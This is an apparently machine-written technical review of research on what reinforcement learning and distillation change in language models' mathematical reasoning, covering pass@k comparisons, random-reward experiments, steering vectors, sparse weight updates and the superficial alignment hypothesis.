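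The base model caught up with the RL-trained model on ordinary pass@k, as before, but it stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data was collected, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. But the two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and RL training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems that the training had not covered.

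The checker was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and it might be biased towards the tidy style that RL produces. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes, and they checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand. They found a gap between the two models whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all. This makes it fairly likely that RL improves the quality of reasoning on hard problems, at least for this pair of models.

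They also give a theoretical reason to expect this, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, and with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a large group the average scores are

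$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes correct reasoning more frequent and flawed reasoning less frequent, but only among chains that the model can already write. If $p_c$ is zero, there are no correct chains to reinforce. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' view of RL, even though Wen and colleagues present their work as a challenge to it.

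### Better answers from the same weights

A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is not much use unless something picks out the correct attempt. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the model's own probabilities can do much of this work. Their method doesn't change the weights, reward correct answers or use worked examples. It makes probable solutions more probable by sampling a whole text $x$ in proportion to

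$$p(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, which has only one continuation, or step B, which has two equally likely ones. The complete solution through A has a probability of 0.45, and the two through B have 0.275 each. Low-temperature sampling uses the probabilities of the first steps, 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, and chooses A only 31 per cent of the time. Karan and Du's method uses the probabilities of complete solutions and chooses A 78 per cent of the time. It is therefore less likely to choose a probable first step that leads only to improbable solutions.

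Calculating $p(x)^\alpha$ for every possible text is impossible, so the researchers approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version $x'$ with a probability of

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such proposals the model starts the next block. The whole process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

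The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answering each question once. The RL version had trained only on maths problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500 the new method achieved 87 per cent of the improvement from RL, and low temperature alone achieved 67 per cent. Much of what looks like better reasoning after RL can therefore come from choosing more carefully among things the model would already write. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. (Changing a base model's activations can also bring out reasoning without any training.)

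The paper's most dramatic result is less informative. Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.2 per cent on programming with the new method and 13.4 per cent after RL, but RL had lowered its score from 21.3 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini was also an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model.

### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be accurate. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards.

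The result did not hold up elsewhere. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's own gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. The review describes three competing explanations:

- RL algorithms limit how far one update can change a token's probability, a step called clipping. With random rewards, clipping may reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, and this model often solved problems by writing code-like steps, which worked well.
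- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Strong models may benefit in general. Some researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they also found gains in models from other families.

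The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to such details. A model that starts with an unusually low score can gain many points just by learning to present its answers properly. Karan and Du gained 19.4 points on the same benchmark by lowering the temperature of the same model, almost as much as Shao and colleagues gained from random rewards, though the two tests may have used different settings.

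*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports related experiments on OLMo-2. Random rewards changed two versions of the model by different amounts, even when both were trained on identical attempts. Another test used strings of random tokens in place of problems, and the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before them. The rewards contained no useful information, so it must have come from the model and the instruction.

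The leaked benchmark also weakens the evidence from Qwen models that base models can reason. If a model has memorised many MATH500 problems, its success within 256 attempts may be partly recall. Results on newer problems are more trustworthy, and Wen and colleagues found RL's clearest advantage on one such set, AIME 2025. Experiments with random rewards show that some of the gains from RL come from eliciting abilities the base model already has, but tests on clean benchmarks suggest that correct rewards do more than that.

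### New combinations of old skills

Some researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped RL too early or covered too few subjects. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer, found new reasoning patterns but also a drop in pass@k. They also mention AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model from 2025, which outperformed its starting model even when each had up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems.

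Other researchers have used artificial tasks, where they can be more confident that the base model has not seen the solution. Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL could teach a model to apply several functions in sequence. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), in its review of the dispute, reports that after RL, models could handle new combinations that the base model could not. This would be a real extension of ability, since a model that can double a number and can add three to a number can't necessarily do one after the other.

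*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its tasks are chains of algebra problems in which the model must use each result in the next problem. RL on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had previously seen worked examples of two-problem chains, but brought no improvement if it had learned only the individual skills.

*OMEGA* (2025) also found that RL on separate maths skills rarely helped models combine them. Models often scored above 69 per cent on each of two skills alone but failed on problems that needed both. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks works better and also improves the individual skills.

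RL can therefore extend a model's ability to combine skills, but usually only if the model has some examples of combined skills to learn from. A few examples that combine two skills may be enough for it to learn to combine five. Whether a model with those examples already has the ability to combine five depends on how much of the longer solution one thinks the examples contain.

### Controlling what the model has read

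In most of these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the base model saw during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial maths problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then used RL on problems of various lengths. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky answers could not inflate the scores.

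The best results came from RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally.

| Operations needed | Base model in 128 attempts | Effect of RL on 11–14 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Higher pass@1, no change in pass@128 |
| 11–14 | Solves some | Higher pass@128 |
| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 |

The gains in pass@128 reached 42 per cent. They vanished when the RL problems were too easy, because the model had nothing new to learn from them, or too hard, because it almost never earned a reward.

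This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly used familiar types of maths and programming, where a base model can solve most problems in enough attempts, while Yuan and colleagues used unfamiliar combinations, where it can't. All three rows of the table come from the same kind of training, but the first matches Yue and colleagues' results and the other two match Yuan and colleagues'.

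A second experiment tested how much pretraining data models need from a setting before RL can extend their skills to it. During pretraining, the models learned to solve long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but saw only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. When the two-operation problems made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data, RL on both settings failed to make the skills transfer. When they made up 1 per cent, the models could solve problems with up to 20 operations in the second setting after RL.

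These were very small models trained on only one kind of problem, so the 1 per cent threshold probably doesn't apply to large models trained on ordinary text. RL could also have produced the result for 15 to 20 operations without teaching the model a new kind of step. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem is about 0.004 per cent, and the chance that any of 128 attempts succeeds is only about 1 in 200. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem 36 per cent of the time on its first attempt. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether ability is defined by the problems a model can solve or by the steps it can perform, since RL only made those steps more reliable.

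### Why reward succeeds where prediction fails

Even when pretraining has taught a model how to solve a problem, next-token prediction alone may not make it use that method. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The answer is easy to find by going through the bits and updating a running result, but learning to find it in a single step is believed to require an impractical number of training examples.

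The researchers trained transformers from scratch on a mixture of two kinds of answer. Long answers, which made up a share $p$ of the data, gave the running result after every bit. Short answers gave only the final result. With 50 bits and $p=0.25$, the networks learned to write long answers correctly but could only guess at short ones. They also reproduced the proportions in the data, so when sampled normally they were right

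$$0.25 + \frac{0.75}{2} = 62.5\%$$

of the time. When they always chose the most probable token, they did no better than chance, even after training on millions of sequences.

A long answer starts with the first bit, and so do half of the short guesses, by chance. Once the network has written that bit, continuing therefore has a weight of $p$ and stopping has a weight of $(1-p)/2$. Continuing is more probable only if $p$ is above one third, and the researchers found the same threshold in their experiments.

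RL changes these proportions. All the long answers earn a reward, but only half of the short ones do. If the network then trains on its own correct answers, the share of long answers becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which raises 0.25 to 0.40 in one round, already above the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose quickly from chance to 100 per cent, and answers grew from 1 token to 50. RL didn't have to teach the network how to calculate parity. It made the network stop imitating the short answers in its training data.

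RL can also promote a correct solution that is rare, which Karan and Du's method could not do here. Each of the two short guesses has a probability of 0.375, and the long answer has a probability of 0.25, so sampling in proportion to the fourth power of these probabilities would reduce the share of long answers to about 9 per cent. The method favours probable text, so it helps only when the correct solutions are also the probable ones.

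Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the training data already contain correct worked solutions. This builds part of the conclusion into the experiment, and it leaves untested what RL would do for a problem whose method appears nowhere in the data. They argue that the assumption is reasonable for text from the whole internet, and they report similar effects in Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long solutions. Starting RL too early sometimes failed even though the answers became longer, presumably because the network had not yet learned to write long answers correctly.

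### What a base model's mistakes show

Chan and colleagues object to testing base models for reasoning because of the instruction-following confound, which the parity networks illustrate. Most answers in the networks' training data were short, so answering briefly was good prediction but a bad way to solve the problem. Counting a short answer as failed reasoning assumes that the network's output was optimized for correctness.

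Chan and colleagues compare marking base models for correctness to misusing a classifier that doctors have trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If someone used it to predict patients' sex and found that it did worse on older people, the result would be little evidence of how a classifier trained to predict sex would perform. Better training text does not remove the problem. In OLMo's pretraining data, the researchers found passages that deliberately demonstrate a common mistake about supply and demand and an incorrect solution to a probability problem. They think it is fair to mark tuned models for correctness, because tuning teaches a model to follow a request with text that fulfils it.

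Pass@k partly answers this objection because it counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled attempts is correct, even if the rest are wrong. A valid solution to an unfamiliar problem is evidence of ability whatever the model was trained to do, if the solution is too long and specific to be luck. A failure is harder to interpret because it could reflect what the model was trained to do rather than a lack of ability.

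Chan and colleagues' objection is therefore a bigger problem for those who think RL creates new abilities. To show that RL has extended a model's reasoning, they have to establish that the base model could not solve the problem, and its failure under one prompt is weak evidence of that. This objection applies less to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because their models' training text contained only problems followed by worked solutions.

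Developers face the same difficulty with larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter base model, says that scores varied widely with the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt. Longer examples generally helped on MATH500, but on harder problems they could restrict how long the model reasoned. The developers therefore removed the examples and used pass@k with many samples. They found that this also worked well for Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model, which could solve difficult problems without examples, though infrequently.

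These results show that base models well above 32 billion parameters can solve hard problems before RL, but they don't compare the same models before and after it. The AliceAI model's training included a stage devoted to reasoning, and its developers found pass@k especially informative after that stage. Many recent base models have similarly been trained on chains of thought during pretraining or midtraining. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this makes a large difference. In the work they cite, Llama models, which usually gain less from RL than Qwen models, reached comparable results after midtraining on structured reasoning text.

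A recent base model's ability to reason is weak evidence about what it could have learned from ordinary text, because it may have learned to reason during midtraining, from text chosen because it demonstrates reasoning. Midtraining usually keeps the next-token objective, so the ability may still come from next-token prediction.

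## What does reasoning training change inside the model?

Repeated sampling can show which problems a model solves before and after reinforcement learning (RL), but not how RL changed the network. Researchers study those changes with model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model. The versions usually differ in many ways, most of which may have nothing to do with reasoning. Constructive model diffing tests which differences matter by adding candidate differences to the base model and checking whether it starts to perform like the trained one.

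In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to mathematical reasoning. They concluded that base models already have the skills they need, and that reasoning training mainly teaches them when to use each one. In a revised version for ICML 2026, they limit this conclusion to RL and argue that distillation also teaches models how to reason.

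### Steering a base model through a solution

The researchers first sorted the sentences in trained models' chains of thought into kinds. They collected about 430,000 sentences from answers to 12,102 exam-style questions, and averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence to get one vector $x$. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a dictionary of directions:

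$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the three largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Such dictionaries usually have thousands of entries, but these had at most 50, so each entry had to cover a class of sentences. Another language model named the classes, which include "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" and "Generating Candidate Answers".

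The classes are reasonably stable. When Venhoff and colleagues trained one autoencoder five times from different starting points, 93 per cent of the entries matched between runs on average. When a person named the autoencoder's 15 classes without seeing the model's names, eight of the names matched fully and six partly. However, some classes reflect the subject matter as much as the reasoning, such as one RL-trained model's class for "Legal Findings and Conclusions".

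Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* that kinds of reasoning step differ inside a network as well as in their wording. They trained classifiers to recognise eight kinds of step from the activations of Qwen3-8B. These scored 0.94 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while classifiers given only the words scored 0.85.

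The second stage was to learn a steering vector for each class. The trained model wrote solutions to 9,794 questions, and the base model read them, predicting the next token at every position. Wherever its top prediction differed from what the trained model had written, the researchers used that position as a training example for the corresponding class $c$. They learned a vector $V_c$ and a small network that sets its strength $\alpha$ from the base model's activation $h$:

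$$h' = h + \alpha(h,c)\,V_c$$

They adjusted the vectors and the small network to make the trained model's token more probable, and left the base model's weights alone. So the objective was next-token prediction on the trained model's text, as in distillation, but they had far fewer parameters to adjust.

The last stage combines the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the solution while the trained model processes the same text. The trained model's activations indicate what kind of step should come next, and the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations.

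One problem was to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried $a=8$, $b=-8$ and $c=1$, which gives the correct answer of 17. Its solution doesn't explain where these values came from or prove that no others do better, so the answer may be partly memorized. But trained reasoning models typically question a first estimate and look for a better one, and here the base model did so with steering on about 12 per cent of its tokens.

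### How much of the gap the hybrid closes

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the gap recovered, which is the hybrid's improvement over the base model as a share of the trained model's improvement. Their largest RL-trained model is Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, the base model scored 69.5 per cent, the hybrid 95.5 and the trained model 97.2:

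$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{95.5-69.5}{97.2-69.5} = \frac{26.0}{27.7} \approx 94\%$$

The 2026 version covers nine pairs of base and trained models.

| Trained models | Pairs | Average gap recovered | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 4 | 76% | 5–12% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 8.5% | 12–23% |
| Supervised training and RL (QwQ-32B) | 1 | about 20% | 23% |

Including QwQ-32B raises the average for distillation to 11 per cent, and the table's figure of about 20 per cent for that model comes from this increase.

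These results are very different from those in the October 2025 version, which covered the four distilled models and QwQ-32B. In that version, the hybrids recovered about 42 per cent of the gap on average for the distilled models, and the best result was 91 per cent, for QwQ-32B on MATH500. At the time, Venhoff and colleagues described QwQ-32B as a product of RL, and suggested that distillation too might mainly teach models when to use their skills.

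Some of the decline probably comes from a fairer method. The 2025 hybrid tried each vector at several strengths and kept the token to which the trained model gave the highest probability, so the trained model helped choose the words as well as the type of step. The newer hybrid sets the strength from the base model's activations instead.

The percentage of the gap recovered is also unreliable when the gap is small. For one distilled pair in 2025, the 82 per cent recovered on GSM8K was only 1.8 points out of 2.2. In another pair, the distilled model scored 3 points lower than its base model.

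### Does RL teach "when"?

If RL mainly teaches a model when to use each skill, a hybrid should do much worse when it applies the vectors at the wrong moments. Venhoff and colleagues tested this in 2025 with QwQ-32B on MATH500. Their hybrid also had a general vector trained on whole solutions rather than on one class of sentence.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
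| General vector plus random directions | 77.2% |
| General vector plus class vectors in random order | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| Trained model | 86.4% |

Most of the hybrid's 21-point improvement came from making the base model write more like a reasoning model in general. The general vector, which is the same for every kind of step, produced 13.4 of those points on its own. Timing also matters, since choosing the right class of step improved accuracy by 6.6 points compared with choosing at random.

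A change of prompt may have a similar effect. In the 2026 experiments, the base model was given only the question and a space for the answer, because the researchers wanted any reasoning to come from the vectors. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 per cent on GSM8K this way, compared with 92.6 per cent in the 2025 version, which used a chain-of-thought prompt. If the two tests were otherwise comparable, the prompt alone would recover 83 per cent of the gap. This supports the claim that the base model already has the skills to solve these problems. It also suggests that the model can usually get the timing right on its own once it starts reasoning.

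Another problem is that the trained model may give the base model more information than when to use a skill. Venhoff and colleagues argued in 2025 that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of different problems. But the hybrid also receives a sequence of choices between the vectors. If it steers 36 tokens of a 300-token solution, using one of 15 vectors each time, the sequence can carry about 140 bits ($36 \times \log_2 15$), while a three-digit answer needs only about 10.

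The vectors are too crude to contain an answer, but they could still signal that the base model is about to make a mistake. The researchers trained them only at positions where the base model's first choice differed from the trained model's, so adding one should tend to push the base model away from what it was about to write. If a vector is added just before an arithmetic error, the trained model may be contributing its knowledge of arithmetic as well as its timing. To rule this out, researchers could give the trained model a different problem with the same sequence of steps and use its choices to steer the base model on the original problem.

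The tests are also all mathematical, and the four RL-trained models come from one project and one family of base models, Qwen. Qwen models already do unusually well on maths without much training, as the experiments with random rewards showed. It is unclear whether the same vectors would help with law or medicine, or whether they would work as well in a base model with less exposure to maths.

### Does distillation teach "how"?

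Venhoff and colleagues' evidence about distillation is weaker because it consists mostly of failed attempts to steer the base model. A hybrid can fail because the base model lacks a skill or because the steering vectors are poor.

Some evidence suggests that the vectors were poor for some distilled models. The researchers cut off the solutions they trained on at 2,048 tokens, but models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often write much more. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, wrote about 3,900 tokens per MATH500 problem in a separate study of its internal features, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026). The vectors may therefore have learned little from the later parts of solutions, where a model is more likely to check its work.

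In the 14-billion-parameter distilled pair, the classes "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers" made up 99 per cent of the steering on MATH500, with "Problem Restatement" alone making up 82 per cent. Steering a base model to keep restating the problem is unlikely to reveal everything it can do.

The conclusion about distillation may still be right. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. That is better evidence of new ability than a failed attempt at steering.

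### A direction for changing course

Reasoning training might also give a new role to something the base model already represents. This would differ from learning when to use an existing skill, because the base model would have only one of the parts the skill needs. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

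One paper studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. For example, when a distilled model had to find an ant's shortest route along the edges of a cube, it considered unfolding the cube and then wrote "wait, another approach is to think about the cube in terms of its geometry".

Ward and colleagues had both models read the distilled model's solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before the points where the text changed course, then subtracted the average activation across the solutions overall. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

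Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as much as adding its own. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore had a representation related to backtracking, but apparently no mechanism that turned it into backtracking. The direction did not directly make the word "wait" more probable either, so it seems to represent something more abstract. (It might represent that a line of thought has run out, for example, which a model could notice in someone else's writing without being disposed to act on it.)

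This fits the later claim that distillation changes more than timing. The 2025 hybrid recovered only 3.5 per cent of the gap on MATH500 with the same pair of models.

The evidence comes from a single pair of models, though, and the direction explains only part of the behaviour. The direction was active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes inactive before backtracking. Random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often. The steering tests counted only certain words, so they would have missed a base model that changed course without writing "wait" or "hmm".

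Galichin and colleagues studied the same two models and found much less continuity. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the distilled model and identified 46 features that were active during uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then looked for these features in autoencoders trained on different combinations of model and text.

| Model | Text it read | Share of the 46 features found |
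|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary text | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning text | 4% |
| Distilled | Ordinary text | 0% |
| Distilled | Reasoning text | 51–60% |

The second row is the most informative, because it shows that the features hardly appeared even when the base model read the same kind of text. Galichin and colleagues conclude that these features emerge only after reasoning training.

The conflict with Ward and colleagues may partly come from how similar each group required two directions to be before counting them as the same. Galichin and colleagues counted a feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other autoencoder. Ward and colleagues' two directions, at 0.74, would only just have passed. Galichin and colleagues' method also missed 40 to 49 per cent of the features in the distilled model itself. Training could have rotated or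 sharpened representations that already existed, which would produce both sets of results.

Galichin and colleagues also steered the distilled model with individual features. Steering with one feature raised its score on AIME 2024 from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, but that is four more problems out of 30, and it was the best result among ten features they had selected for closer study. The gains on MATH500 were at most 2.2 points.

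### Vectors trained by reward

The hybrid depends on a trained model for guidance. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, removed this dependence by training the steering vectors with RL. They added one vector to the residual stream after each layer, froze the original weights, and adjusted the vectors to increase reward on maths problems. Each vector was the same for every token and problem.

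For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors contain about 100,000 numbers in total, while the model has more than 7 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Before training, most probable token each time | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| RL on the vectors only | 42.9% | 25.8% |
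| RL on all the weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors recovered about 97 per cent of the improvement from full RL in the Qwen model and 96 per cent in the Llama model, measured against ordinary sampling from the models before training. In the Llama model, though, always choosing the most probable token produces two-thirds of the improvement without any training.

A constant vector can't determine when a model checks its work and when it calculates, so whatever decides the order of the steps must already be in the frozen network. This is further evidence against a literal reading of the claim that RL teaches "when". In these models, at least, a constant vector is enough to bring out what might be called a latent reasoning mode, which includes the timing of its steps.

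Sinii and colleagues traced how some of the vectors work by training them one layer at a time. The vector after the Qwen model's last layer mostly raises the probability that the answer starts with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the untrained model by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of this vector's effect. Presumably an answer that begins this way tends to continue with "To solve this problem, we need to", followed by a worked solution.

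Adding "To" improved the score by about the same amount with ordinary sampling as with always choosing the most probable token. Adding "To" and always choosing the most probable token therefore brings the Qwen model to about 35 per cent, roughly 70 per cent of the way from its starting score to its score after full RL, without changing any weights.

The vector in the second-to-last layer also promotes "To", but it works differently. It favours words like "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early. It acts mainly through the feed-forward block, and the attention heads still read from the same tokens as before.

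The best single vectors were in the middle layers and brought the Qwen model to about 40 per cent. Their effects are harder to trace because they pass through many more layers, so the simplest explanations apply only to the weaker vectors. Middle-layer vectors might change how the model computes intermediate results, not just how it begins or formats an answer.

The vectors also partly transfer between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved the instruction-tuned version 74 per cent as much as vectors trained on that version did. Transfer between Qwen models varied more, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B worse.

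### How many weights have to change

A constant vector adds the same thing everywhere, but a slightly more flexible change can respond to its input. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + b\,a^\top, \qquad W'x = Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

The vector $b$ works like a steering vector, and $a^\top x$ sets its strength according to how far the current input $x$ points along the direction $a$. The adapter can therefore learn both what to add and when to add it. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses adapters of this kind, and Venhoff and colleagues report that these adapters recover 73 to 90 per cent of what full training achieves.

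Ordinary RL makes a more complex change than this. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms. They found that only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights changed, even though RL was free to adjust all of them, and that different random seeds, datasets and algorithms changed many of the same ones. By contrast, supervised training leaves only about 5 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025).

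RL may change the network more extensively than these figures suggest. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all the weight matrices changed, and that the change to each was almost full-rank, meaning that it could affect nearly every direction the matrix can represent. A sparse change can still be full-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns alters 0.02 per cent of its entries, but can affect its response to every possible input. A count of changed weights also leaves out changes below some threshold, which could add up.

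Mukherjee and colleagues found similarly sparse changes in almost every matrix. This bears on another hypothesis from 2025, that reasoning is located mainly in the output projections of attention, the matrices that combine the attention heads' results before they are added to the residual stream. If reasoning training worked mainly through these matrices, one might expect it to change them much more than the others.

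Sinii and colleagues' results provide a more direct test, but only for one layer. In the last layer of the Qwen model, part of the steering vector's effect passed through the output projection of a single attention head. But training a vector at a point after the attention heads worked just as well, so this route wasn't necessary. Neither result rules out the hypothesis, since a matrix can be essential to reasoning even if training hardly changes it. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by copying only the output projections from a trained model into its base model, and doing the same with other sets of matrices of equal size.

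### Small changes and new abilities

A small change to a network can give it an ability it did not have before, so finding that training changed little does not show that the ability was already there. Suppose an adding machine never carries a 1 because one wire is disconnected. Reconnecting the wire lets it add 36 and 59, which it could not do before, even though nearly all the parts were already there.

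Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction may be an example of this. The representation existed in the base model, but it had no effect on backtracking until training connected it to other parts of the model. Whether the base model already had the ability to backtrack depends on whether having the parts is enough, even if they don't yet work together.

Even a small change can also contain a lot of information. The vectors in Sinii and colleagues' work contain 100,000 numbers, which take up about 200 kilobytes at 16 bits each, as much as a short book. They probably hold far less new knowledge than that, because a frozen network can respond to a constant vector in only a limited number of ways, but we can't infer this from the count alone.

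Supervised training changes most of the weights, but this doesn't show that it changes the model's reasoning to the same extent, because much of the change could affect only the length, vocabulary and format of the model's answers.

The small changes do show that much of the trained model's performance depends on pretraining. If 100,000 numbers can bring a model close to the result of full RL, its calculations must mostly use weights that RL did not change. To test whether the vectors also give the model new abilities, researchers could apply them to problems that the base model fails in 1,024 attempts, and check each step of any solutions. If the steered model solved many of these problems, a tiny change would have produced a new ability. The vectors would just have made existing successes more frequent if the steered model solved only problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

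## Can reasoning be kept apart from style, persona and safety training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can improve a model's reasoning with very small changes to the network. But much behavioural tuning has other aims, such as making a model polite, giving it the persona of a helpful assistant or teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. If reasoning is separate from these traits, developers should be able to train the traits without changing how well the model reasons.

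### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early, strong version of this idea in *LIMA*, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for that tuning. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without any RL. On 300 new prompts, people rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases.

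Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model write a response and checked which token its base model would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. The two models' first choices matched 77.7 per cent of the time, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and warnings.

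Like average loss, though, this count gives every token the same weight, even when a single token decides whether the answer is right. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, print a solution of more than a hundred tokens in which a tuned Llama 2 model adds $204, $160 and $330 to get $694. Most of the tokens on which its base model disagreed were stylistic, but at one position the base model would have written 8 instead of 6, making the total $894.

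Chen and colleagues also tested how much of tuning is superficial. They trained only the output layer of a base model, the unembedding matrix, to imitate the tuned model. This removed all the unsafe responses that their tests detected, as full tuning did, but produced on average only 58 per cent of full tuning's improvement in maths. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 3.7 to 14.0 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent after full tuning. Much of the improvement came from starting answers with words like "To find the total cost", which led the model to work in steps.

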